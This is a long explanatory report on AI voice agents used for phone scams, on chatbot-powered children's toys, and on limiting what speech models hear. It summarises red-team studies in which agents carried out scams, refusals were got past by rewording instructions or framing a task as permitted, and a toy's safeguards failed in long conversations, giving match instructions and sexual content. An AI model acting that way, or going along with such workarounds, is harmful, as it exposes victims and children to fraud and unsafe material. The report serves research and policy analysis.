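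A simple program can send fraudulent email to thousands of people, as Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*. Phone fraud reportedly succeeds more often, but it needs staff, typically in call centres in poorer countries. In the formula for successful misuses, voice agents would therefore mainly raise the number of attempts each offender can make.

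### Two experiments from 2024

Research on automated phone scams began soon after voice agents became available, and two early experiments tested different parts of the problem. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an agent could carry out the practical steps. They connected GPT-4o to a web browser and gave it instructions for five common scams. A researcher then talked to the agent, playing a gullible victim. They ran each scam five times on real websites and counted a run as a success only if the scam reached its goal, such as money leaving the account.

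| Scam | Successes in five runs | Cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | $0.28 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | $0.19 |
| Transferring cryptocurrency | 2 | $0.12 |
| Transferring money from a bank account | 1 | $2.51 |
| Posing as a tax official to collect a gift card | 1 | $0.17 |

The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 runs, or 36%. The costs leave out the failed runs. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, including them brings the average cost to about $1.80 per success, and the cost of the one bank transfer to $12.55. The success rates for individual scams are very uncertain, since one success in five runs is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%.

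Many of the failures came from misheard usernames and passwords, and others from the bank's complicated website. In the successful transfer, though, the agent made 26 actions in three minutes and recovered from several mistakes. Rising scores on customer service tasks show that voice agents have since become far better at listening and using software at the same time. The 36% is therefore probably too low for a current agent with an equally gullible victim, but the experiment couldn't measure how many people would be that gullible.

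Figueiredo and colleagues tested whether a voice agent could persuade people to give up protected information over the phone. They recruited 240 people through Prolific to play a secretary at an invented company, with invented data to protect. Each participant took three phone calls without knowing that the caller was software. Two calls were harmless, such as one from a courier who needed the company's address. In the third, the caller tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, or the secretary's password or social security number. The software was a cascaded system built from commercial services by the researchers, with GPT-4 Turbo as its language model.

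In total, 124 participants (52%) gave away the sensitive information. The result depended heavily on how much warning they had received.

| Instructions to the participants (60 in each group) | Gave the information |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 (77%) |
| Also, don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 (58%) |
| Also, examples of sensitive information | 23 (38%) |
| Also, the company has already suffered such phone attacks | 20 (33%) |

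Participants gave up the phone number most often (61%), followed by the social security number (50%) and the password (44%). These rates are probably higher than a scammer would get, because the participants had nothing to lose and were doing a paid task in which helping callers was part of the job. But the software knew only the participant's name, and a real scammer may know much more. The experiment had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether software is better or worse than a person at getting this information.

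The callers' artificial sound didn't protect people much. When the researchers revealed that the callers were software, 82% of participants said they had recognised this immediately or after a few exchanges. Some of that may be hindsight, but if the answers are accurate, at least 81 of the 240 participants recognised the caller as an AI and still gave it the information.

Participants also complained about long pauses and the software talking over them, and one wanted to hear an occasional "mhmm". Full-duplex models have largely fixed these faults. More realistic calls may help scammers somewhat. Participants who found the voice realistic were more likely to disclose information, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2).

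### The cost of a call

The fraudulent calls cost an average of $0.39 each. Dividing this by each group's success rate gives $0.50 per successful call in the group with the least warning and $1.16 in the group with the most. The synthetic voice accounted for 72% of the cost.

Prices have fallen since. In September 2026, OpenAI began selling GPT-Live-1 to outside developers for $0.05 a minute. At that price, listening and speaking would cost 9 cents for a 109-second call, the average length in the experiment. In 2024, speech recognition, the language model and the voice together cost about 35 cents. The 9 cents excludes any background model, which a simple conversation may not need.

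Even so, software may not save a scammer much per call. Suppose a human caller earns $3 an hour and makes 20 calls an hour. Each call costs 15 cents in wages, less than half the $0.39 per call for the automated system from 2024. The larger advantage of software is volume. A person who makes 200 calls a day and deceives 2% of the people called has 4 victims. Software that makes 10,000 calls and deceives 0.2% has 20 victims, at a cost of $195 each at the 2024 price. (All of these numbers are invented except the $0.39.) A voice agent could thus be one-tenth as persuasive as a human caller and still deceive five times as many people, provided that nobody stops the calls.

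### What the fraud statistics count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 internet crime complaints related to AI, with losses of $893,346,472. Older adults lost $352 million of this, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

These figures don't isolate voice agents. A complaint counts as "AI related" if it mentions AI, so the figures cover chatbot-written messages, fake profiles and doctored videos as well as voices. They could also include someone who invested in a bogus AI company. But they miss victims who never realised that the scammer had used AI, and the FBI believes there are many of these in investment fraud.

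Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71% of the AI-related losses. The category most closely tied to voice is the "distress" scam, in which the scammer clones the voice of a relative who is supposedly in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams, about 0.6% of the total. Fake technical support ($19.5 million) and impersonation of government officials ($7.1 million) also often involve phone calls. The three categories add up to about $32 million, less than 4% of the total. This is only a rough indication, because some of that money was lost online and some of the other categories will include calls. The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete and covers only 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses.

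None of these categories separates calls in which software held the conversation from calls in which a person used a cloned voice, and victims often couldn't tell the FBI which it was. Text may still matter more than voice for reaching people. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) reports that Americans lost over $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, and that scammers most often made contact by automated text message.

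In a well-known case from early 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The call was an automated message that involved no speech understanding, and older technology could have delivered an impressionist's recording instead.

### Checks by the model's provider

Both teams in 2024 ran into refusals. GPT-4o sometimes declined to handle login details, and GPT-4 Turbo rejected instructions that openly asked it to deceive someone. Each team got past the refusals by changing its instructions. Newer models may be harder to trick into helping, but they can't refuse every sentence that an honest bank clerk might say.

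A provider of a hosted model can also monitor conversations. Developers use OpenAI's GPT-Realtime voice models through its Realtime API. According to the company's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), classifiers run during sessions on this API and can halt a conversation that breaks the rules on harmful content.

Fraudulent calls are rare, so a classifier that halts individual calls can stop far more honest calls than fraudulent ones. Suppose 1 in 10,000 calls is fraudulent, and the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of honest calls. In a million calls, it would halt 90 fraudulent ones and about 10,000 honest ones. A provider can do better by looking at all the calls from one customer. If an agent asks hundreds of strangers for their passwords, that is much stronger evidence of fraud than any single sentence.

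OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services for spam or deception. Developers must also tell people that they are talking to an AI, unless this is already obvious. These rules give OpenAI grounds to close an account, but a scammer won't disclose that the supposed bank clerk is an AI. Disclosure would not necessarily protect the victim either, since many participants in the 2024 experiment gave information to a caller they said they had recognised as an AI.

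The release of GPT-Live-1 to developers in September made phone agents easier to build. The model supports telephone calls, and OpenAI's documentation describes connecting it through phone services such as Twilio and Telnyx. OpenAI suggests using it for restaurant bookings and customer support. The model transcribes both sides of a call, so text classifiers can be run on the transcripts. It also offers a wider range of ready-made voices than before, with different accents and languages.

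A company that wants a custom voice has to apply through OpenAI's sales staff, who check whether it is eligible. The announcement doesn't give the criteria. This review should make it harder to imitate a particular person, but like GPT-4o's restriction to preset voices, it does little against a scammer who poses as someone the victim doesn't know. Figueiredo and colleagues' system used only ready-made voices.

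The September announcement lists no other safety conditions specific to phone calls and doesn't mention the session classifiers that OpenAI described in May. The general ban on deception covers all of OpenAI's services. Supported audio from the API also carries GPT-Live's watermark, and anyone can check a recording for it with OpenAI's public verification tool.

The cascaded system from 2024 relied on at least four companies, which supplied the phone line, speech recognition, language model and voice. Any of them could have closed the account, but none was well placed to understand the whole scheme. A scammer using GPT-Live-1 needs fewer suppliers, but OpenAI handles both sides of the conversation, so it is better placed to notice the fraud.

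### Identity checks and call signing

American phone companies must know who their customers are before letting them make calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, requires "affirmative, effective" measures but doesn't prescribe the steps. Some companies "do the bare minimum (or worse)", according to the *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026). In April 2026, the FCC proposed specifying the checks more closely and fining companies for each illegal call.

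Phone companies also sign calls digitally under STIR/SHAKEN. The company that originates a call attaches a signature with one of three levels of trust. At the highest level, the company vouches for the customer and their right to use the number. At the middle level, it knows the customer but hasn't verified that right. The lowest level is for unverified calls, such as those arriving from other networks. The company that delivers the call uses the level to decide whether to connect it, label it as likely spam, or block it.

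Call signing makes it harder to fake a caller ID, but a scammer with a properly registered number can still get the highest attestation level. The signature covers only the call's routing data, so, as the Congressional Research Service explains, it can't be used to tell whether the call is a scam or whether the caller will use AI. Only about 45% of call traffic carries the highest level, partly because smaller companies still use old equipment.

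When an illegal calling campaign is discovered, an industry group can trace the calls back from one phone company to the next until it finds where they began. Companies have 24 hours to answer its requests. The FCC can remove a company from the Robocall Mitigation Database, after which other companies must refuse its calls. It removed 185 companies in early August 2025, all of which had turned up in traces of suspicious calls, and over 1,200 more later that month. In July 2026, the FCC (2026) proposed stricter conditions for joining and staying in the database.

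These measures can stop many scammers at once by cutting off the company that serves them, and they require no proof that a particular call used AI. They are weaker against calls from abroad, where a large share of illegal robocalls begin. In November 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to American phone numbers, as reported by Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

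### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, callers generally need a person's consent before they call a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. In 2024, the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" because "a person is not speaking them", as quoted in JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions*. The ruling covers voice agents that hold a conversation as well as recordings. Except in emergencies and some exempt cases, the caller needs prior consent and has to identify who is responsible for the call.

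The ruling helps the authorities because an unsolicited AI call can be illegal even if they can't prove fraud. It probably deters few scammers, who are breaking the law anyway and rarely pay fines. The FCC can impose fines but has to ask the Department of Justice to collect them in court. The department pursued two of nine cases the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023. One later case ended in a $10 million penalty that the company couldn't afford.

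Phone companies are easier to find than their customers. In August 2024, Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million for transmitting robocalls that used a cloned voice and false caller IDs, and to check its customers' information more thoroughly.

The consent requirement was still in force in October 2026, but the FCC was considering an exception. Club for Growth, a conservative group, had asked it to let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without consent. According to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the group argues this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". The request was still pending on 20 October, according to The Dispute Index's *Political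 AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

The exception wouldn't make fraud legal, and some laws against deceiving voters would still apply. But if people became used to unsolicited calls from AI voices, an AI voice would be less of a warning sign. Phone companies would also find it harder to tell illegal campaigns from legal ones by their calling patterns.

Two bills pending in Congress in May 2026 would add to the ruling. One would require robocallers to disclose that they are using AI to imitate a human, and would raise some penalties. The other would give the FCC's authority over AI-generated phone messages a firmer basis in law.

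### Warnings on the phone

Phone companies and apps can warn people before they answer. They label a call as likely spam if, for example, its number is used to make many calls in a short time or to call from several places. Apps such as Truecaller also use reports from other users. These warnings depend on the number and how it is used, so they apply equally to human and automated callers.

Call labels based on volume are fairly well suited to detecting voice agents. The software attracts scammers because it can make so many calls, but an operator who wants 10,000 conversations a day has to place at least 10,000 calls, which is conspicuous. Scammers respond by changing numbers, and one who makes only a few well-researched calls may never trigger a label.

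The app Robokiller, which answers suspected scammers with recorded messages to waste their time, may lose its value against voice agents. A human caller loses part of a working day to these messages, but they would cost the operator of a voice agent only a few cents a minute.

Figueiredo and colleagues suggest detecting AI callers from their speech, the timing of their replies and their calling patterns. The first two clues will probably become less reliable as synthetic voices improve and full-duplex models reply faster. Software could also flag suspicious requests, such as a supposed bank clerk asking for a password, whether the caller is a person or an AI. But people would have to let software monitor their private calls.

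The best experimental evidence that warnings work comes from Figueiredo and colleagues, whose strongest instructions cut disclosure by more than half. However, their participants read or heard the warning just before the calls, so a bank leaflet from six months earlier would probably reduce disclosure less.

### When the caller runs an open-weight model

A scammer who runs an open-weight model doesn't need an account with a model provider. Scammers can also build a cascaded system from open-weight parts, including the one that generates the synthetic voice.

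| Control | Effect if the caller runs an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works only if the caller leaves it intact and can't get round it |
| Session classifiers and account closures | None |
| Limits on custom voices | None, unless the caller uses a hosted voice service |
| Identity checks by phone companies | Unchanged |
| Call signing and tracing | Unchanged |
| Consent rule for AI voices | Unchanged in law, if the authorities can find the caller |
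| Spam labels and warnings | Unchanged |

If phone fraud is automated with an open-weight model, the only remaining controls are those that don't depend on the model. These controls also apply to human scammers and have not stopped them. Automated fraud would therefore face about the same obstacles as fraud by human callers, but there would be more calls to catch.

In 2024, hosted models had an advantage over open-weight ones, which gave the companies hosting them some control over misuse. Figueiredo and colleagues evaluated both kinds and chose OpenAI's models because they understood the context better, replied faster and spoke more fluently. A scammer might have made the same choice and exposed himself to OpenAI's monitoring. As open-weight models improve, scammers have less reason to take that risk.

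This limits what stricter rules at OpenAI or its competitors can achieve. It also makes the phone companies' identity checks more important, because anyone who wants to call ordinary phone numbers still needs a company to carry the calls. Calls through apps such as WhatsApp bypass call signing, so the only safeguards are the app's own checks and the judgement of the person who answers.

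## Talking toys: chatbots for children too young to type

A four-year-old can't type a question or read the answer, so text chatbots have a rough, unintended age limit. Talking toys remove it by letting a child press a teddy bear's paw or call a robot by name, ask a question and hear the answer. There is little evidence that speech has brought many adults with limited literacy to general-purpose chatbots, but toymakers sell these products specifically for children, some as young as three.

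Older talking toys could say only what their writers had prepared. Mattel's Hello Barbie, from 2015, sent a recording of the child's speech to a server, which chose a reply from thousands of scripted lines. Newer toys use a general language model that writes a new answer to any question, so nobody can check all the answers in advance.

### The 2025 toy tests

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four of these toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The toys cost $97 to $199 each. One, Robot MINI, couldn't stay connected to the internet long enough to be tested. The others were Grok, a stuffed rocket from Curio (unrelated to xAI's model of the same name); Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a screen; and Kumma, a teddy bear from Singapore-based FoloToy.

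The researchers asked each toy about guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags. They also brought up sex, drugs and violence, both early in a conversation and in conversations that lasted 10 minutes to an hour.

| | Curio's Grok | Miko 3 | Kumma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages in the marketing | 3–12 | 5–10 | None given |
| Told the researchers where to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Plastic bags, matches, knives, pills |
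| Mature topics in long conversations | Kept to its limits | Couldn't hold a long conversation | Discussed sexually explicit subjects |
| When it records | Whenever it is on | After hearing its name | While the user presses its paw |
| What parents can review | Full transcripts | A summary of activities | Nothing |

Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. When the researchers switched it to a model from the French company Mistral, the toy explained step by step how to light a match and added that matches are for grown-ups.

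Early in a conversation, all three toys mostly dodged mature topics or sent the user to an adult. Kumma's safeguards failed in longer conversations. After a researcher introduced a sexual topic, the bear discussed it in detail and brought up others that the researcher hadn't mentioned. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. Miko 3 treated most questions as the start of a new conversation, which makes it less engaging but avoids this problem. Tests with only one request and one answer, like those Feng and colleagues ran on ten speech models, can't detect this problem.

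Murray and colleagues present these answers as a sample and don't report how often each occurred. The toys also gave different answers to the same question at different times, so the tests show what can go wrong but not how often.

Speech gave children access to these toys, but it probably contributed little to the unsafe answers. All three toys appear to be cascaded systems, since Curio and Miko convert recordings into text and Kumma's owner can swap GPT-4o for other language models. If so, the model would have received much the same words had somebody typed them. The researchers didn't try typing the same conversations, which would have shown whether speech made a difference.

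One failure did come from speech recognition. Miko 3 sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and started talking about the game. This happened to several researchers, even with the user's age set to 5, though the robot never described the game's violence.

### What happened to Kumma

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. FoloToy's marketing director told The Register that the company would suspend sales of the bear and begin a safety audit, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN that the company had since withdrawn all its AI toys, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

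OpenAI also cut off FoloToy's access to its models. Gizmodo's *AI-Powered Teddy Bear Caught Talking About Sexual Fetishes* quotes a spokesperson: "We suspended this developer for violating our policies." A December news article, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, reports that the suspension came the day after PIRG's report and that OpenAI didn't disclose the terms.

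By December the bear was on sale again. PIRG reported that the toy no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual topics from the first test. According to AFP, FoloToy's website said that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The better answers could come from FoloToy's audit, the change of model, or both. Fixing answers that a consumer group has just publicised is also easier than making a toy safe on every subject.

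OpenAI suspended FoloToy quickly once the findings were public. It had told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations, but there is no sign that the monitoring detected the problems with Kumma before PIRG did. The suspension also applied only to OpenAI's models. The match instructions had come from Mistral's model, and FoloToy could keep selling a talking bear by finding another supplier.

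### Accidents, broken rules and misuse

OpenAI confirmed that FoloToy broke its rules but didn't name the rule. It requires developers to "keep minors safe" and forbids them to expose minors to sexual content, and Kumma's answers plainly conflict with both requirements. Nothing suggests that FoloToy wanted the bear to talk this way, so the company seems to have been careless rather than trying to use GPT-4o for harm.

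The tests also show that a child could receive unsafe material without looking for it, but not that any child did, because the researchers asked the questions themselves. How likely this is depends on the subject. A small child may well ask where the matches are, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child is unlikely to use the sexual term they introduced. The greater concern is that a single word, perhaps overheard from an older sibling, could prompt the bear to bring up subjects the child would never have thought to ask about.

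Neither the children nor FoloToy deliberately misused the model. Toys raise the number of people with access in the formula for successful misuses, but the share of small children who try to do harm with a chatbot must be close to zero. The formula therefore leaves out most of the risk from toys, which is to the children who use them.

Deliberate misuse is more likely to come from someone who obtains a toy's recordings. Murray and colleagues cite an expert who says that three seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice, so a scammer could use the recordings to imitate the child in distress. Setting up Kumma required an unsecured wireless connection, which in theory let people nearby see data from the toy. The researchers found no case of anyone doing this.

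### Age limits and parental controls

OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use any of its models, but it let toymakers build on them, subject to its rules on protecting minors. An age limit on accounts does little to stop young children from using the models through toys, because the toymaker holds the account and the child never signs up. OpenAI gives developers tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues couldn't find out whether toymakers have to use them.

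Parents had little control either. American privacy law requires a company to get a parent's consent before it collects data from a child, but Kumma started talking without asking for it. Parents could enter background information about their child on FoloToy's website, but doing so had no clear effect on the bear's answers.

Miko 3 let parents set the child's age and block up to 15 words or phrases, but it still told a supposed five-year-old where to find matches. The screen-time limits advertised with its paid subscription covered only part of the phone app, so the robot kept going after the 30 minutes the researchers had allowed. It also reported 19 minutes of use in a week when they had used it for over an hour.

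Curio's transcripts were more useful, since a parent could read what the toy had said, but only after the child had heard it. None of the toys alerted parents when a conversation turned to a sensitive subject, and none let them switch the toy off remotely. Alerts should be fairly easy to add to a cascaded system because a moderation classifier can scan the transcript as it appears.

### Recognising a child's voice

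A speech model could also apply stricter rules whenever it hears a child. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Pro could usually recognise a child's voice and still often answered as if to an adult. Telling the model in writing that the speaker was a child worked much better.

For toys, the written statement is the better option. The maker already knows that most users are children and can say so in the model's instructions. This also works in a cascaded system and doesn't require analyzing anyone's voice.

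Voice-based age estimation makes more sense in a general-purpose app, where a child may pick up a parent's phone. Suppose 5% of an app's users are children, and a detector recognises 83% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for children. (The 83% is Gemini 3 Pro's rate in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and the other two numbers are invented.) Among 1,000 users, it would place about 42 children and 48 adults under stricter rules and miss 8 children. More than half of the people it flagged would be adults, and some of them would have to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document. Flagging that many adults may be acceptable if the stricter rules only make answers more cautious, but not if they lock people out.

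The detector also has to analyse everybody's voice, including those of children whose parents haven't agreed to it, before the app can identify whom to protect. The loss of privacy depends largely on what the company keeps. Curio says it promptly deletes recordings and keeps transcripts for 90 days. Miko's policy allows it to store biometric data, which can include face scans, for up to three years. Murray and colleagues found no policy at all for Kumma. An app could estimate the speaker's age, keep only the result and delete the recording, but users would have to trust the company to do so. Many may not, since a large share of the adults in Holtermann and colleagues' survey said they would avoid a chatbot that drew such conclusions from their voice.

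### Bans in California and New York

California's governor signed the first state ban on chatbot toys on 10 September 2026. Until 1 January 2031, nobody may make or sell a toy containing a "companion chatbot" in the state (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The law defines a toy as a product for use in play by children under 16. The findings about sexual topics, matches and knives directly influenced the debate, and Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, repeated them in a press release (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*). The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1.

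New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban. Governor Kathy Hochul accused some toys of "saying harmful things, planting ideas" (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). The ban takes effect at the end of February 2027, too late for Christmas 2026, and companies that break it face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Cluley, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*).

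Both laws define the banned chatbots by the companionship they offer rather than by unsafe answers. California's definition requires that the system be able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. New York uses its existing definition of an "AI companion", which involves remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about emotions, according to the Business Council of New York State's memo on another bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*.

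A toymaker might therefore argue that a toy with no memory is legal. Miko 3 remembered at most a few exchanges in PIRG's tests. A court might still reject the argument, because Miko 3's packaging addresses the child as "best buddy" and Kumma introduces itself as "your best AI friend". If the court accepted it, the ban would miss some of the answers that prompted it, since a toy without memory can still tell a child where the knives are.

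The bans also leave young children other ways to talk to chatbots. California exempts voice-controlled speakers that neither form a relationship with the user nor tend to elicit emotional responses. A child can still talk to a chatbot on a parent's phone. Foreign sellers may be hard to police. Kumma, for example, ships from China to customers.

Other laws cover chatbots in general. A New York law that Hochul signed in October requires companies to block "harmful features" for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). California expanded its age-checking requirements in September (DanvilleSanRamon). Elsewhere, lawmakers have made less progress on toys. By June 2026, a member of Congress had introduced a federal bill and a Maryland bill had died (Pluribus News, *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*).

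### The case for the toys

The main argument for the toys is educational. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which talking to an AI chatbot improved results in primary school classes in English as a foreign language. Speech would matter even more for children who can't read yet. But Murray and colleagues also note that researchers want systems designed for specific lessons, whereas the toys use general-purpose chatbots. The study is therefore better evidence for a reading tutor than for a toy that will discuss any topic.

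The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that the ban could cover tutoring tools that use play. It was criticising a version that applied to products for children under 18. Lowering the age to 16 doesn't answer the objection, because the ban could still cover a tutor for six-year-olds. A ban also treats careful and careless makers alike, even though Curio's rocket kept to its limits far better than Kumma did.

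The think tank adds that a temporary ban only postpones the safety questions. Padilla responds that the pause gives lawmakers time to write proper standards. However, California's law doesn't require anyone to write them.

Safer answers wouldn't satisfy all the critics, because some object to children befriending the toys at all. When a researcher asked Miko 3 how it would feel if they left, it replied that it would be "very sad". In OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay warns that such toys can create false trust and replace time with other people. Nobody has yet followed children who grew up with these toys long enough to test this. If the critics are right, the bans will protect children in the two states, but any long-term evidence will have to come from places where the toys are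 still sold.

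## A proposal to let models hear no more than they need

A toymaker can tell a language model in writing that the user is a child, so the model doesn't have to hear the child's voice. He, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *The Model Hears You* that a speech model should receive only a transcript if it needs only the user's words, because a voice also reveals things that others could misuse.

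The Princeton researchers take this idea from computer security, where the principle of least privilege goes back at least to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Under this principle, each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. A PDF reader doesn't need the microphone, and a bank teller can look up a customer's balance without seeing their credit history. Limiting access reduces the harm that faulty software or a dishonest teller can do.

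By this standard, an end-to-end model has more access than many tasks need. He and colleagues think developers adopted the design mainly because they wanted faster replies and it had worked for images. A written description of a photograph leaves out much of what a model needs to answer questions about it, but a transcript of a spoken command usually leaves out very little.

### Naming speakers from their voices

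To show what the extra access makes possible, He and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could name 12 public figures. For each person, they cut 150 clips of 5, 10 or 15 seconds from YouTube videos published after the model's training data ended. They first gave GPT-4o a transcript of each clip and discarded those whose speaker it could identify from the words alone. They then played it the remaining 1,346 of the 1,800 clips.

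OpenAI had reported that GPT-4o correctly refused 98% of requests to identify a speaker. When instructions presented the task as permitted, it refused to identify the speaker in only about 5% of the clips. When it answered, it was right about 47% of the time overall, but its accuracy varied greatly from person to person. The table shows six of the 12 people.

| Speaker | Clips left for GPT-4o | GPT-4o refused | GPT-4o correct when it answered | Gemini 2.0 Flash correct when it answered |
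|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 31 | 16.1% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Kamala Harris | 131 | 6.9% | 72.1% | 32.2% |
| Barack Obama | 92 | 2.2% | 64.4% | 35.3% |
| Billie Eilish (singer) | 105 | 10.5% | 42.6% | 13.3% |
| Fei-Fei Li (AI researcher) | 130 | 3.1% | 35.7% | 30.2% |
| Ocean Vuong (poet) | 139 | 6.5% | 11.5% | 4.1% |

Gemini almost never refused. The open-weight model Qwen2-Audio got no more than 23% right for anyone and often gave no name.

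The 100% score for Trump is based on only 26 answered clips. Each person's clips came from at most two hours of video and could overlap, so they are not independent tests. The researchers also ran each clip with five versions of the instructions and took the most common answer, counting ties in favour of the right name, which makes the scores slightly too high. More importantly, these people are famous, and the model had probably encountered their voices with their names during training, so it couldn't name a stranger the same way. To identify a private person, an operator would need a labelled recording for comparison, and the experiment didn't test that.

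### Emotion at work

He and colleagues tested emotion recognition with 174 recordings of eight actors speaking 12 neutral sentences in a happy or an angry voice. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to refuse any request to infer emotions at work or in education, which EU law restricts. The user then asked it to identify the emotion of a client talking to a paralegal, and urged it to ignore restrictions.

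GPT-4o refused only 43.1% of these requests, but it refused all of them when it received the transcripts without the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-Audio never refused the recordings.

When GPT-4o answered, it correctly labeled 84.6% of the happy clips and 48.3% of the angry ones. It had only two options, so its score on the angry clips was no better than chance. Its score on the happy clips was high partly because it answered "happy" for about two-thirds of the clips.

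The refusal rate also depended on the story. He and colleagues report in the longer version of their paper that GPT-4o refused 86.8% of the requests when the speaker was a secretary in a meeting. One possible reason for the difference is that a secretary is plainly at work, whereas a law firm's client may not be. That can't fully explain the results, because the model always refused the client's requests when they were given as transcripts. The voice itself seems to have made the model more likely to answer.

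These experiments were small and used acted emotions, and all three models are old by late-2026 standards. They show that refusals can fail when the model receives the speaker's voice, but the exact percentages are a poor guide to current products.

### What an operator could do with a voice

Suppose an employer runs a phone line on which staff can report wrongdoing anonymously. The employer might be able to work out who called by using a speech model and some recordings of staff meetings. A shop could use a similar system to guess which callers are well off and quote them higher prices. In both cases the operator, not the caller, misuses the system.

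In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much 13 speech models could infer about ordinary speakers. They used 22,064 real recordings, mostly from public lectures, and checked the answers against biographies and other records. The open-weight models identified the speaker's gender correctly 93% of the time on average and hardly ever refused. GPT-4o's audio model refused 63% of gender questions and all weight questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about 1% of gender questions and got 94% right.

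Models were much less reliable on social attributes. Among models that rarely refused to guess income, accuracy ranged from 2% to 61%. An operator who relied on such guesses would often be wrong but could still do harm. When He and colleagues got GPT-4o to guess speakers' ethnicity, it was right 91% of the time for Black Americans and never for Middle Eastern, Native American or Pacific Islander speakers. A landlord who screened callers this way would discriminate against some people because of their actual ethnicity and others because the model guessed it wrong.

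Several weak guesses about a speaker can also identify them when combined. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) inferred a set of attributes for each speaker from several recordings, and 31.9% of the speakers had an inferred combination that nobody else in the dataset shared. With the true attributes, the share was 38.9%, so errors in the guesses gave only modest protection. A smaller share of people would be unique in a larger group, but an employer may need to tell apart only a few dozen.

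A determined operator doesn't need a language model for any of this, because specialised software for matching voices already exists. The speech model makes it easier because the operator can ask about any attribute in plain language, on every call, without training a separate program for each attribute.

The proposal is weak if the operator decides what the model hears, because least privilege is then self-restraint, which protects callers from a careless company but not from a dishonest one. Even a cascaded system leaves the operator with the recording unless somebody deletes it. The principle becomes a real barrier only when someone other than the operator applies it. For instance, the user's phone could transcribe the speech and send only the text, or the model's provider could offer a version that accepts only text. He and colleagues cite earlier systems that protect speech before it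 reaches a server, but note that these lose some accuracy.

### A command assistant and a pronunciation tutor

The choice of design depends on the task. When someone tells a kitchen assistant, "Set a timer for ten minutes," the assistant needs only the instruction and the number. Speech recognition can supply both, so under least privilege the language model receives those six words and nothing about the speaker's age, mood or accent. Little is lost as long as the software transcribes the words correctly.

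Now suppose the same person is learning English and says "ship" when the exercise calls for "sheep". Speech recognition often uses context to choose the most likely word, so it may write "sheep" and hide the mistake. The tutor has to detect how the learner formed the vowel, where the stress fell and how the pitch moved, which a transcript doesn't show. He and colleagues therefore accept that this task justifies an end-to-end model.

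The tutor still doesn't need the speaker's identity. In principle, the developer could hide it by altering the voice so that it no longer matches the learner's, while keeping the vowels and rhythm. Accent is harder to remove because the tutor has to assess it, so the altered voice would probably still reveal the learner's first language and may reveal where they come from.

What the assistant needs to know can also change with the request. Before it reads out private messages, it has to know that the speaker is the owner and not a visitor. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a set of tests for such situations, requires a model to identify the speaker by voice before sharing a secret. Under least privilege, a separate program can compare the voice with the owner's and pass only "owner" or "not the owner" to the language model, which then doesn't need the sound.

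### Removing part of the voice

Voice anonymisation gives a model more than a transcript but less than the full recording. The software separates a speaker's words from their vocal characteristics, replaces those characteristics with an artificial speaker's, and generates new audio. Useful cues such as emotion are hard to keep because the same sounds also convey the speaker's identity.

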